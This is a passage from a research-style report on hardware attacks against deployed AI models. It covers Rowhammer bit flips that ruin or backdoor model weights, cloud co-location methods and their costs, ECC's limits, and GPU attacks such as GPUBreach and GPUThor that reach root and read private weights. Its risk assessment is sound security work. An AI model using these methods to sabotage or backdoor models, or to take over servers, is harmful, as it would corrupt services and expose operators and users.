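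To find bits likely to ruin the victim's model when flipped, the researchers trained ten stand-in models with the same structure on random noise, compiled them and looked for flips that ruined all ten. About 70 per cent of these flips also ruined the victim's model, compared with 2 per cent of flips chosen at random. At that rate, an attacker should need about 1.4 attempts on average (1/0.7), which matches the average they measured in 45 Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 memory. After each flip, the attacker used ordinary queries to check whether the model had failed, and tried another bit if it hadn't. The preparation took an average of about 41 hours per model, but the attacker could reuse the results against any model with the same structure and compiler.

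Some of these flips can make a classifier give the same answer to almost every input, and one made a generator of handwritten digits produce almost nothing but 1s and 9s. Without the weights, however, the attacker can't be sure which answer a given flip will favour. Chen and colleagues call this a "high risk, high return" strategy. They tested only image models on CPUs, the largest with 23.5 million weights. They tried some language-processing models, but the compilers supported these poorly.

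### Closed and open models

If a developer keeps a frontier model's weights private, an attacker can't carry out most of the precise attacks without an insider, a break-in or a way to read the server's memory. Crude sabotage might still be possible, but there is little evidence that it would work on systems of this kind. FrameFlip and the attack on compiled models both targeted image models running on CPUs, whereas large language models mostly run on GPUs or similar accelerators. JITterFlip is closer to this setting because it damaged language models running on a GPU.

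An attacker can meet the white-box condition for a popular open-weight model by downloading it, and one search works against everyone who runs the same file. For a second victim, the attacker would have to repeat the memory mapping but not the search, which took OneFlip 72 hours on ImageNet.

It is unclear how many operators are exposed in this way. Li and colleagues rate the practical risk of OneFlip as low, partly because many companies keep their models confidential. Cai and colleagues say it is popular to download a public model from a site such as Hugging Face and fine-tune it, because training a large one from scratch costs so much. Neither group gives figures. Both may be right, since many confidential models probably began as public ones. To use WBP against such a model, an attacker needs only the public model it started from, not the final weights, but must be on the machine while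 the fine-tuning runs.

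## How could an attacker's program end up on the server that runs the model?

The simplest way for a stranger to get a program onto a model's server is to rent space there. Cloud customers can't choose who shares their server, but they can keep launching programs until one lands on the target's server. Since 2009 researchers have done this on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, usually for less than $30 an attempt. Their targets were ordinary programs, but models that run on GPUs are harder to reach because the customer running the model often has the whole GPU or server to itself.

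An attacker can also get a program onto the server without renting anything, for example with a stolen password or through malicious software that the victim installs. Unlike renting, these routes have no general success rate or price, because they depend on the victim's own security.

### Virtual machines, 2009 to 2015

*Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) was the first study of this kind. The researchers used EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, when the smallest type cost $0.10 an hour. In each trial they started one virtual machine as the victim, launched 20 more from another account within five minutes, and checked whether any of the 20 had landed on the victim's server. At least one had in 12 of 30 trials (40 per cent). In a longer test, the success rate was about the same two days after the victims had started.

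Twenty launches were enough because EC2 tended to put new virtual machines on the same small set of physical machines. The researchers also tried the method twice on trial servers that another company, RightScale, ran on EC2. Both times, the second round of launches put one of their virtual machines on the same physical machine as a trial server.

Cloud providers later used virtual private clouds to separate their customers' internal networks from one another. This blocked the network measurements that Ristenpart and colleagues had used to locate victims, but in *A Measurement Study on Co-residence Threat inside the Cloud*, Xu, Wang and Wu (2015) demonstrated a new way to achieve co-location on the separated networks.

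*A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared EC2 with Google's and Microsoft's equivalents, with at least 190 trials on each over three months. In each trial, one account launched 10, 20 or 30 victim virtual machines, and another launched at least as many attacker machines. A trial succeeded if any attacker machine shared a server with any victim machine.

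As a yardstick, they calculated how often this would happen if a provider placed every virtual machine at random among 1,000 servers. For ten attackers and ten victims, the chance is

1 − (1 − 10/1,000)^10 ≈ 0.10

On Microsoft's Azure, launching ten attacker virtual machines soon after ten victim machines put an attacker on the same server as a victim in every trial. With 20 of each, random placement would do this 33 per cent of the time, but the best timing on EC2 did it every time. The best timing differed between providers, and on EC2 the wrong timing never worked. A trial cost between 14 cents and about $8.

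These rates are rough, since the researchers ran each combination of settings at most nine times. They also used only one victim account, and they acknowledge that the provider may have happened to treat it like the attacker's. Every trial in the less popular data centres they tested produced at least one shared server, which matters for smaller providers because those data centres presumably have fewer servers.

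### Serverless clouds, 2024 and 2025

In serverless computing, the customer uploads code, and the provider decides where to run it and how many copies to start. This gives the attacker less control than renting a virtual machine. In *Everywhere All at Once*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also prevents co-location. They studied Google Cloud Run in three US data centres, using one account as the attacker and two as victims. The victim usually ran 100 copies of a small program.

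Simply launching many programs often failed. The attacker started 4,800 copies of its program, but in four of the six combinations of victim account and data centre, none shared a server with any of the victim's copies. In the other two, they shared servers with 81 and 100 per cent of the victim's copies. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Cloud Run keeping each account's programs on a preferred set of servers. If the attacker's set overlaps with the victim's, sharing a server is easy. If not, the attacker's programs may keep landing on the wrong servers.

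But heavy demand makes Cloud Run spread a program's copies beyond the preferred servers. The researchers exploited this to reach at least one of the victim's copies in every attempt, partly because the victim had many copies. On average, they reached between 61 and 100 per cent of the copies, depending on the account and data centre. That range is a better estimate of an attacker's chance of reaching a victim with only one copy. Each attempt cost an estimated $23 to $27. In the largest data centre, the researchers counted at least 1,702 servers and had programs on 904 of them at once.

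Zhao and colleagues reported this to Google in August 2023, and Google passed it to its Trust & Safety team as an abuse risk. The researchers also note that providers often restrict new accounts, for example to ten copies of a program, and lift the limit only after several months of steady use. An attacker therefore needs to build up months of use or get an established account, which may cost more than the launches.

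In the most recent measurement, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025, *Bit of a Close Talker*) made five attempts on the cheapest plan of Azure Functions, Microsoft's serverless service, and shared a server with the victim every time. The attacker's 64 programs covered 230 servers on average. All the experiments, including the preparatory ones, cost less than $25 in total. Five attempts is a small sample, and a true success rate of 55 per cent would produce five successes about one time in twenty. Still, the result suggests that the problem isn't limited to Google.

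Shao and colleagues also simulated ways of assigning programs to servers and found that purely random placement doesn't protect anyone, because an attacker with enough programs ends up on every server. A scheduler they designed to keep different customers apart cut the success rate from 50 per cent to 6 per cent with five attacking accounts, but with 50 accounts the attackers still succeeded 31 per cent of the time.

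### Landing there and staying there

These studies count an attempt as successful once the two programs share a server. *Kumo* (2026), a simulator for comparing serverless systems, counts sharing a server "at any point during execution." For Rowhammer, the attacker's program has to stay longer, since Yao and colleagues took about five hours to map the weak cells in each memory bank.

Keeping one small copy of the program busy on Cloud Run for five hours costs about 45 cents, at the price of about 9 cents an hour that Zhao and colleagues give. However, Cloud Run can stop a busy copy and restart it on another server, and it shuts down idle copies within about 15 minutes. When the researchers left copies running for a week, they could observe most of the servers for less than the full week, but many for at least a day.

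Zhao, Morrison and colleagues took up the next stage in a second paper, *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024). They found that a program could extract information from its neighbour even though other tenants' activity creates a lot of noise and serverless programs leave the attacker little time. Extracting information is different from flipping bits, so the paper shows only that a crowded cloud server doesn't rule out delicate attacks in general.

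### How the attacker can tell

Providers don't tell customers who else is using the same server, but in 2009 an attacker could find out from network addresses. Ristenpart and colleagues checked this method using their own virtual machines, which sent each other messages by causing delays on a shared hard disk. Between machines whose addresses indicated that they shared a server, 60 of 62 messages arrived intact.

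Since providers hid the addresses, attackers have had to rely on the effects of shared hardware to find a victim. A program that slows down a server's memory also slows down the other programs on that server. Varadarajan and colleagues used this to test whether they shared a server with a victim that wasn't cooperating. They slowed the memory from their own virtual machine and measured how long the victim's website took to respond. The test worked on a site that ran on three web servers, but with nine the signal was too weak, because most requests went to servers that the attacker hadn't slowed. A large AI service that spreads its requests over many servers would have similar protection, at least against this test.

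In the two serverless studies, the researchers controlled both the attacker's and the victim's accounts, so the victim programs could report which server they were on. The success rates therefore measure only how often the attacker's program landed on the same server as the victim's. A real attacker would also need to recognise the victim.

A language model on a shared server may be easy to recognise. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attack between two tenants who rent separate GPUs in the same server. The attacker's program times its own access to the host memory, which slows down when the neighbour's GPU sends data there. The delays show when the neighbour is busy and for how long. The attacker could use them to estimate the lengths of a language model's answers, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99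 with the true lengths. An attacker who also had access to the model's public service could compare the neighbour's busy periods with the answers to their own requests.

### What the search costs

If every launch has the same chance p of landing beside the victim, independently of the others, the attacker needs 1/p launches on average. Varadarajan and colleagues' yardstick of random placement among 1,000 servers gives a simple example. For one victim on one server, p is 1/1,000. The cheapest virtual machine in their study cost $0.026 an hour, and if each launch uses one hour,

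expected cost = (1/p) × price = 1,000 × $0.026 = $26

An unlucky attacker would pay more than the expected cost. A 95 per cent chance of success takes about 3,000 launches, or $78. These figures assume 1,000 servers, a number kept deliberately low to favour the attacker. Varadarajan and colleagues cite 50,000 servers for the smallest data centre that Amazon had reported, which would raise the expected cost to $1,300.

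The search was cheaper than that on real providers. In the 2009 experiment, a round of 20 launches cost $2 and succeeded 40 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attacker would need 2.5 rounds on average (1/0.4), which would cost $5.

The formula can be wrong in either direction, because launches on a real cloud aren't independent. On Cloud Run, for example, an attacker whose set of preferred servers doesn't overlap with the victim's can launch thousands of programs without success, then succeed almost at once after changing method. The attacker's cost also depends on the price of a GPU. If a share of one cost $1 an hour, the 1,000 launches in the example would cost $1,000 instead of $26. An individual criminal could afford even that, so the price of launches is unlikely to stop anyone who has a reasonable chance of landing on the right server.

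A dedicated host, which is a physical server that the provider reserves for a single customer, removes that chance. The provider places no stranger's programs there, so p is zero and no number of launches is enough. This protects only against strangers who pay the provider to run their programs, not against an attacker who takes over the customer's own account or a program already running on the server.

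Shao and colleagues compared the price of dedicated hosts with serverless computing for a service that handles 30 million short requests a year. The cheapest dedicated server cost $323 a month at Amazon and $444 at Microsoft, while the serverless versions cost $17 and $33. A dedicated host is therefore much more expensive for a small program, but a company that already needs a whole server for its model pays little or nothing extra.

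### Which tenants share memory

An attacker on the same server as the victim must also share the right memory with it. The GPU attack by Lin and colleagues requires both tenants' data to be in the same memory bank. Whether this is possible depends on what the provider rents out.

| Arrangement | What the customer rents | Shares host memory with other tenants? | Shares GPU memory with other tenants? |
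|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-machine rental | A server with all its GPUs | No | No |
| Whole-processor rental | One or more GPUs in a shared server | Yes | No |
| Time-slicing | Turns on one GPU | Usually | Yes |
| Hardware partitioning | A fixed part of one GPU | Usually | Same card, but separate sections of its memory |

Renting a whole machine keeps other customers off it, as a dedicated host does, whatever the provider calls the arrangement. Ristenpart and colleagues saw an early version of this on EC2, where virtual machines of the largest types apparently each had a server to themselves. Large language models often need several GPUs, and a model that uses all the GPUs in a server leaves none for a stranger to rent.

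When customers rent whole GPUs, each GPU and the memory on its card have only one tenant. However, everyone on the server still shares the host memory, as the 2026 timing attack shows. Another tenant may therefore be able to damage whatever stays there, such as the program code that JITterFlip corrupted or the weights of a model that runs on the CPU.

Time-slicing leaves both tenants' data on one card, as in the attack by Lin and colleagues. They also consider the attack feasible when several users run programs on one card at once, each using a small part of its computing power. Some experimental serverless systems share GPUs this way.

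Hardware partitioning also divides one card among several tenants who run at the same time, but the card itself enforces the division. NVIDIA's version, called Multi-Instance GPU, gives each partition its own section of memory and its own path to it, so two tenants' data should never lie in the same bank. This should block the kind of attack Lin and colleagues describe, although tenants in different partitions may still share host memory.

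### Where models actually run

None of the four studies that measured success rates looked at GPU servers, so p has not been measured for a model on a rented GPU. Providers reveal little that would help to estimate it. Varadarajan and colleagues say that cloud companies generally don't publish how they place virtual machines, and Zhao and colleagues say the same of serverless services. Most of what is known about AI hosting comes from research papers that describe it in passing.

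The large cloud providers once rented out only whole GPUs, but several now also divide them. Customers can rent a virtual machine with a share of a GPU from Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud or the smaller provider Vultr. It is unclear how many of these customers run models that anyone would want to corrupt. In January 2025, Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA and the large cloud providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, about their attack, but this warning doesn't show that the providers' customers were exposed.

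Companies that offer models to the public often rent their hardware too. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, describes model providers that rent processors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and have no control over who the other customers are. In some configurations, it says, those customers share the same physical servers. It also says a finished model can stay in GPU memory unchanged through millions of requests. This helps a Rowhammer attacker, but the memory in *CloakLM*'s example is HBM, in which the GPUHammer researchers produced no bit flips.

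Serverless hosting of models is the closest match to the 2024 and 2025 experiments. Yang et al. (2026) say that Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba all report it as a common use of their serverless platforms. If such a model is small enough to run on a CPU, its weights are in host memory, and the co-location results apply fairly directly. They apply much less well to a large language model, which needs far more memory than the programs tested. The largest victim programs Zhao and colleagues tried had four processors and 4 gigabytes of memory.

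Customers of a shared inference service, who all send requests to the same model, don't run their own programs on its server. They supply text or images, which the provider's software processes. Services that let customers upload a model together with its program do put each customer's code on the provider's hardware.

Co-location may be easiest on university clusters and shared workstations. *TEXAS* (Motta, 2026) lists research clusters and multi-user workstations, along with clouds, as places where GPU sharing is now widespread. If a cluster has 20 machines and assigns jobs at random, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average to land on the model's machine, and a user may pay nothing for them. A shared workstation is a single machine, so the first attempt always succeeds. The difficulty is getting an account. Administrators know who their users are, so the attacker would have to be a member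 of the institution or have stolen a member's password. The same is true inside a company whose employees take turns on its GPUs.

### One particular victim, or any victim

Ristenpart and colleagues distinguish attackers who want a particular victim from those who "cast a wide net" and would accept any of many. They tested the second approach by launching 1,785 virtual machines over 18 days and comparing their locations with those of 1,686 public web servers on EC2. The virtual machines shared physical machines with 141 of these servers, or 8.4 per cent.

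Even that result is enough for an attacker who will accept any victim, because they need only one. Each victim found took about 13 launches, or $1.27 if each launch used one hour at $0.10. The first 510 launches found about 90 per cent of the 141 victims, so each of those took about four launches, or 40 cents. Finding one chosen victim took an average of 50 launches and $5, even though the attacker knew when that victim had started.

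The opportunist has to work out what the server's other users are running. *Bolt* (2017) presents a system that infers this from how programs on a server slow each other down. In a test on EC2, it correctly identified the characteristics of 385 of 436 programs (88 per cent), taking two to five seconds for each. To plant a backdoor, though, the attacker also needs the model's exact weights.

The opportunist does get to choose the server. They can rent space on several, keep the one whose memory has the most useful weak cells, and wait for a suitable victim to arrive there. An attacker after a particular victim has to work with whatever memory the victim is using. If that memory resists Rowhammer, further launches won't help until the provider moves the victim to another machine.

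An attacker targeting a particular victim has more chances if the victim runs many copies of the model, since only one of the servers needs to have weak memory. However, each copy has its own weights in memory. If a service spreads its requests evenly over 100 copies and the attacker corrupts one, 99 per cent of the requests still go to undamaged copies. To corrupt the whole service, the attacker would have to repeat the attack on every server.

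## Which memory in AI servers can be made to flip?

Researchers have flipped bits in every recent generation of host memory, including DDR4 server memory with ECC and some DDR5. On graphics cards, they have flipped bits only in GDDR6, where attacks have improved quickly. The first attack, published in July 2025, caused eight flips on one workstation card. By August 2026, a later attack had caused tens of thousands of flips on each of four cards and got past ECC on one of them. No one has published a successful attack on the HBM in large data-centre accelerators, although researchers have flipped bits in an HBM chip in a laboratory test.

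### Host memory and its refresh defences

As JITterFlip showed, host memory matters even when the model runs on a separate GPU. This memory has also become easier to disturb. In figures that Lin and colleagues collected for the GPUHammer paper, the smallest number of row openings that flipped a bit in laboratory tests fell from 139,000 in DDR3 to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type found in phones and other small devices.

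A working computer is harder to attack than these numbers suggest, because memory makers have built a defence into their chips since DDR4. With target row refresh (TRR), the chip detects rows that a program keeps opening and refreshes the rows beside them early, before their cells lose too much charge. *Thunderhammer* (2025) explains that the simple attacks used on DDR3, which hammered one or two rows next to the target, fail on DDR4 because of TRR.

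TRR's main weakness is that the chip can track only a few rows at a time. In 2020, the TRRespass attack overloaded this tracking with decoy rows, so the chip failed to track the rows causing the flips. In 2022, the Blacksmith attack opened the damaging rows more often than the decoys. The GPUThor paper (Lin et al.) reports that Blacksmith caused up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte in DDR4, though other DDR4 chips flip much less. Manufacturers don't publish how their versions of TRR work, so an attack that succeeds on one maker's chips may do nothing on another's.

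Attacks have also flipped bits in DDR5. ZenHammer, a 2024 attack on computers with AMD processors, worked on some DDR5 memory, and Phoenix, the attack on virtual machines mentioned earlier, worked despite the error correction inside the chips. There is less evidence on DDR5 than on DDR4, though, and it doesn't show that all DDR5 is vulnerable.

The memory industry has standardised two stronger defences. Refresh management gives a chip extra time to refresh the neighbours of busy rows. Per-row activation counting keeps a separate count for every row, which should make decoys useless because no row can drop off the list. In 2025 Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used either. Sims later reported in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that processors with DDR5 controllers had not implemented refresh management.

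Devices other than the CPU can also do the hammering. *Thunderhammer* describes two earlier attacks, Nethammer and Throwhammer, that flipped bits in host memory through the server's network card. They would relax the requirement that the attacker's code run on the same machine, but both depend on how the server handles network traffic. Nethammer needs network software that bypasses or clears the processor's cache, the small, fast memory that would otherwise handle the repeated accesses. Throwhammer targeted one data-storage program, which lets other machines read its memory directly.

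### How ECC works and when it fails

Servers usually have error-correcting (ECC) memory, which desktop computers usually lack. The most common kind can repair one flipped bit in a block of data and detect two. It stores a few check bits with each block, calculated so that any two valid blocks differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the block is still closest to the original, so the hardware can restore it. After two flips, the block can be equally close to the original and another valid block, so the hardware can report an error but can't repair it.

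Three flips can leave the block one bit away from a different valid block. The hardware then treats the damage as a single error and flips a fourth bit to correct it, which produces a valid block with the wrong data and raises no alarm. Engineers call this silent data corruption. To exploit it, an attacker has to find several weak cells in the same small block and flip them together, which is much harder than flipping one.

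Researchers have flipped bits in host memory. Lin and colleagues cite successful attacks on DDR3 modules with ECC, published in 2019, and on DDR4 servers with ECC, published in 2025 as ECC.fail. For DDR5, they cite attacks on memory with on-die ECC, in which each chip corrects errors in its own cells. A DDR5 server normally also has ECC across the whole memory module, and they list no attack on that combination. This gap is important because new AI servers use such memory. The published attacks on weights in host memory used hardware even less like these servers. OneFlip and DeepHammer, for example, used desktop-class machines with DDR3 or DDR4.

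### Five attacks on graphics cards

Graphics memory was untested until 2025. The attacks published since then differ mainly in how many flips they cause and in the settings of two protections, ECC and the IOMMU. The owner of a workstation card can turn ECC on or off. The IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) is hardware that limits which parts of host memory a device such as a graphics card can reach.

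| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000, ECC off | ECC setting for the attack | IOMMU setting for the attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (July 2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 | Off | Not relevant | Ruined image classifiers |
| GDDRHammer (April 2026) | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | 758 | Off | Off | Control of host memory |
| GeForge (April 2026) | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | 18 | Off | Off | Root on the host |
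| GPUBreach (April 2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 | Off | On | Root on the host |
| GPUThor (August 2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | On, for the A6000 only | On or off, depending on the type of flip | Root on the host |

The flip rates come from Lin and colleagues, who compiled them for the GPUThor paper. Other accounts give different figures. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives GDDRHammer an average of 129 flips per memory bank, where Lin and colleagues give 94.8. A report on the first two April attacks, *new rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running nvidia gpus* (2026), lists 1,171 flips for GeForge on the RTX 3060, a gaming card, and 202 on an "RTX 6000", apparently the A6000. These differences are small compared with the jump in flip rates from the earlier attacks to GPUThor.

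### GPUHammer

In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of an A6000 and got eight flips, each in a different row. Some flips could hit the top exponent bit of a weight stored in a 16-bit format. A single such flip cut the accuracy of each of five well-known image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points. ResNet50, the most accurate of them, fell from 80 per cent to almost zero.

GPU memory is hard to hammer because it takes about four times as long to respond as CPU memory, so a simple attack program can't open rows fast enough. GPUHammer solved this by running many small tasks in parallel on the GPU, which allowed nearly 500,000 row openings in a bank between two refreshes. But most of these had to be spent on decoy rows. Judging by the ratios in the GPUThor paper, the row that did the damage was opened about 17,000 times, only a little more than the 12,300 at which the A6000's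 weakest cells begin to flip. That may explain why GPUHammer found so few flips.

ECC was an effective defence against so few flips. It would have repaired all eight, because each was alone in its row. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that NVIDIA confirmed the problem and advised customers to turn on ECC.

ECC takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory on these cards and can slow programs by up to 10 per cent, and not everyone followed the advice to turn it on. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Tenants can't always turn it on themselves. The provider that rented the A4000, A4500 and A5000 to Lin and colleagues for the GPUThor experiments gave them no way to do so.

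### From one flip to the whole machine

The three attacks of April 2026 flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which control access to its memory, rather than damaging weights directly. If the right bit flips, the attacker's program can edit the page tables and give itself access to everything in the card's memory.

In *GPUBreach*, researchers hammered six memory banks on an A6000 and found 34 flips, nine of them in a usable position. Finding each usable flip took about three hours on average. The attack then needed an average of 17 seconds to take over the card's memory.

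Graphics cards can also read and write host memory, so the corrupted page tables can direct the card there too. If the IOMMU is off, nothing stops the card from reaching all of host memory, and the attacker can overwrite the operating system's record of which users have root. GDDRHammer and GeForge both relied on this. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the IOMMU is off by default in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. Turning it on stops both attacks from reaching the rest of host memory.

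GPUBreach reached root with the IOMMU on. An IOMMU still has to let the card write to the memory it shares with its driver, the privileged software that controls the card. GPUBreach found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver used data from this shared memory without checking it. The attack put false values there, which made the driver overwrite other parts of the operating system. It assumes that the attacker has learned where the operating system keeps certain data, which other published techniques can reveal. This last stage depends on software flaws that NVIDIA could correct, even on cards whose memory still flips.

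### Why control of the host changes the threat

After one usable flip in a page table, the attacker can change any weight with an ordinary write, so the number of changes hardly matters. This makes it easy to change all 44 bits for the TBT backdoor, most of which could not be flipped in real memory, and the 1,475 bits for a ResNet-50 backdoor that was impractical because it needed so many flips.

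The same access can let an attacker read a private model's weights. *GPUBreach* demonstrates this with a language model on a running inference server. An attacker could copy the weights to another computer, search there for useful changes, and then return to make them on the server. Copying the A6000's entire 48 gigabytes takes more than ten seconds, but there is ample time to do so if a model stays loaded for days. *GPUBreach* also reports capturing a cryptographic key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although the key typically stayed in the card's memory for only 0.6 milliseconds.

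An attacker may be able to ruin a model's output without changing its weights. In another test, GPUBreach changed one instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that multiplies matrices on the GPU. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, while their running time changed by less than 7 per cent. Finding the instruction took under two hours using one of the models, and the same change worked on all five. Comparing the weights with a clean copy wouldn't reveal the change. FrameFlip is a similar attack on a library that runs on the CPU.

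An attacker with root on the host also controls the rest of the machine. They can read users' requests, alter the program that serves the model, or replace the model file on disk so that the damage survives a restart. If tenants use containers, which are packaged programs that share one operating system, root gives the attacker access to every tenant on the server.

An attacker with these powers must still meet the other conditions, such as getting a program onto the right card. The method in *GPUBreach* also doesn't work on virtual GPUs that take turns on one card, because that arrangement turns off a memory feature that the attack needs.

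### GPUThor and the failure of ECC

All four earlier attacks spread their row openings fairly evenly between the damaging rows and the decoys. Blacksmith had shown on CPUs that an uneven split causes far more flips, but GPUs tend to merge repeated requests for the same row, which cancels the effect. Lin and colleagues found a way to prevent this merging and worked out how often the TRR defence in GDDR6 acts. GPUThor opens the damaging row up to 110,000 times between refreshes, 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer.

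They compared the two methods on four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards, hammering four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank with ECC off. They also measured how long each method took to find a usable flip and take control of the page tables.

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor's flips per gigabyte | Pairs of flips in one ECC block | Time to take control, GPUHammer | Time to take control, GPUThor |
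|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

Mapping the memory with GPUHammer could take most of a day, and a cloud provider might move the attacker's program in that time. GPUThor shortens the whole attack to about a minute on a card without ECC.

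The pairs of flips are the reason why ECC is no longer enough. The researchers infer that NVIDIA's ECC protects data in blocks of 16 bytes. If n flips fall at random among B blocks, the expected number of pairs that share a block is about

n² / (2B)

A bank of the A6000 holds 128 megabytes, or about 8.4 million blocks. GPUThor's average of 14,311 flips per bank gives

14,311² / (2 × 8,388,608) ≈ 12

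The measured average was 13, so chance alone accounts for nearly all the pairs. With GPUHammer's average of 5.5 flips per bank, the same formula gives about 2 in a million. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so 2,600 times as many flips produce almost 7 million times as many pairs. ECC withstood the earlier attacks because flips were rare, and any method that makes them common enough will defeat it.

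With ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 uncorrectable errors in four banks of the A6000, about one an hour. On this type of card, each such error stops every program on the GPU, including other users', and the card needs a reset. If recovery takes 0.3 hours, as one study of cloud GPUs found, an attacker who does nothing else can keep the card out of service for almost 23 per cent of the time. The researchers estimate that the A5000 would fail every 20 minutes.

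Taking control is harder with ECC on, but they found two ways to do it. One uses double flips, which made up most of the errors. The card detects these, but the GPU's programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds afterwards and can still use the corrupted page tables. If the IOMMU is off, the attack needs less than one millisecond of that time to get root on the host. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in a suitable place.

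The other way uses three flips in one block, which the ECC wrongly treats as correctable. Nothing crashes, so the attacker has time to continue as in GPUBreach and can get root even with the IOMMU on. The researchers found only one such case, but they had searched just 1 per cent of the card's memory, so an attacker who searched more of it would probably find others.

Preparing the attack took about four days with ECC on, compared with about a minute with it off, so ECC still delays an attacker considerably. The final stage took under two minutes with ECC on. The experiment also assumed a single tenant, which makes the memory layout predictable enough to work out in advance where a corrupted record will point. No one has yet shown the attack against ECC on a card that several tenants share.

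### One card or four

Press accounts disagree about how much GPUThor achieved. TNW reports that it gave an ordinary program root access to the host on each of the four cards with ECC enabled. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* lists the same four cards and says that GPUThor defeats ECC and reaches root.

The paper supports that claim for only one card, the A6000. Lin and colleagues had it in their own laboratory and could turn its ECC on. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't allow this, so they ran every experiment on those cards with ECC off. They report that, with ECC off, GPUThor causes many flips on all four cards and can corrupt the page tables.

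The other three cards may well be vulnerable with ECC on. All three had pairs of flips, and the A5000 had nearly six times as many as the A6000, along with two triple flips. But these flips were recorded with ECC off, and using them to gain root access takes several more steps that no one has tried on those cards.

### NVIDIA's notices

In a July 2025 notice, NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main protection. About a year later, GPUThor was the first to demonstrate on a graphics card that ECC could only slow such attacks down, as Sims had warned when reporting on GDDRHammer.

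Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 and told Google, Microsoft and Amazon. TNW dates NVIDIA's new security notice to 21 August, four days before the paper appeared. OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing in the United States, passed the guidance on to its members on 25 August. OSG says the notice, number 5873, gives advice for NVIDIA's GPUs and its system-on-chip products, which combine several kinds of processor on one chip. It adds that GPUThor has no CVE (an entry in the public register of security flaws) and that Rowhammer affects DRAM in general.

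Without a CVE, the problem may not show up in the tools many companies use to scan for known flaws. A software update can't change how the memory cells behave, though NVIDIA can use one to fix the driver flaws that GPUBreach exploited.

The researchers will present GPUThor at ACM CCS, a computer security conference in The Hague, in November 2026. TNW reports that they will release the exploit code on 15 November. Until then, anyone else who wants to use the attack has to rebuild it from the paper. The code for GPUHammer and GPUBreach is already public, and both attacks still work on an A6000 with ECC off.

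### Cards that have not flipped

GPUThor doesn't work on every card with GDDR6. Lin and colleagues also tried it on one gigabyte of memory in each of several other cards that they could rent. They got no flips on the L4, the L40 or other cards of the newer Ada generation. The A10, an Ampere data-centre card, didn't flip either, although it has the same processor design as the A6000. Many AI services run smaller models on cards such as the A10 and L4.

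The researchers suggest that the memory on these cards may have a different version of TRR, or may not be vulnerable at all. Their A6000 had Samsung memory, but they couldn't identify the maker of the memory on the rented cards. Memory type or generation alone is therefore not a safe way to judge whether a card is vulnerable. Sims reports the GDDRHammer findings as covering both Ampere and Ada cards, but names only two demonstrated targets, the RTX 3060 and the A6000, which are both Ampere.

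GDDR7, the successor to GDDR6, has on-die ECC, which repairs single flips inside the chip. This also hides the flips, which would make it harder for an attacker to map the weak cells. Phoenix got past on-die ECC in DDR5, which suggests that GDDR7 won't be immune, but no one has published an attack on GDDR7.

### HBM

HBM is the most important case for frontier AI, because the large accelerators in data centres use it. Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips*, tested an HBM2 chip and found that its bits can be flipped. HBM consists of several stacked memory chips divided into channels, and some channels were much more vulnerable than others, with error rates that differed by up to 79 per cent. According to the GPUHammer paper, it took roughly 20,000 row openings to flip a bit, so the cells are not dramatically more resistant than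 those in GDDR6.

Olgun and colleagues tested a chip using laboratory equipment that controlled the memory directly. They didn't attack an accelerator or a model. An attacker on a cloud server can only run a program on the GPU and has to get past whatever defences the memory has. Olgun and colleagues found one such defence in the chip, a refresh mechanism that its maker had not disclosed.

Attempts to flip bits in HBM on real cards have failed so far. GPUHammer caused no flips on an A100, which has a later version of HBM2, and GPUThor caused none on an A30, which has HBM2. These results are weak evidence that HBM is safe, because the GPUThor team developed their method on GDDR6 and, as with the other rented cards, tested only one gigabyte of the A30's memory. *GPUBreach* notes that NVIDIA's 2025 security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell, the generations that include its H100 and B200 accelerators,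 among those that Rowhammer may affect.

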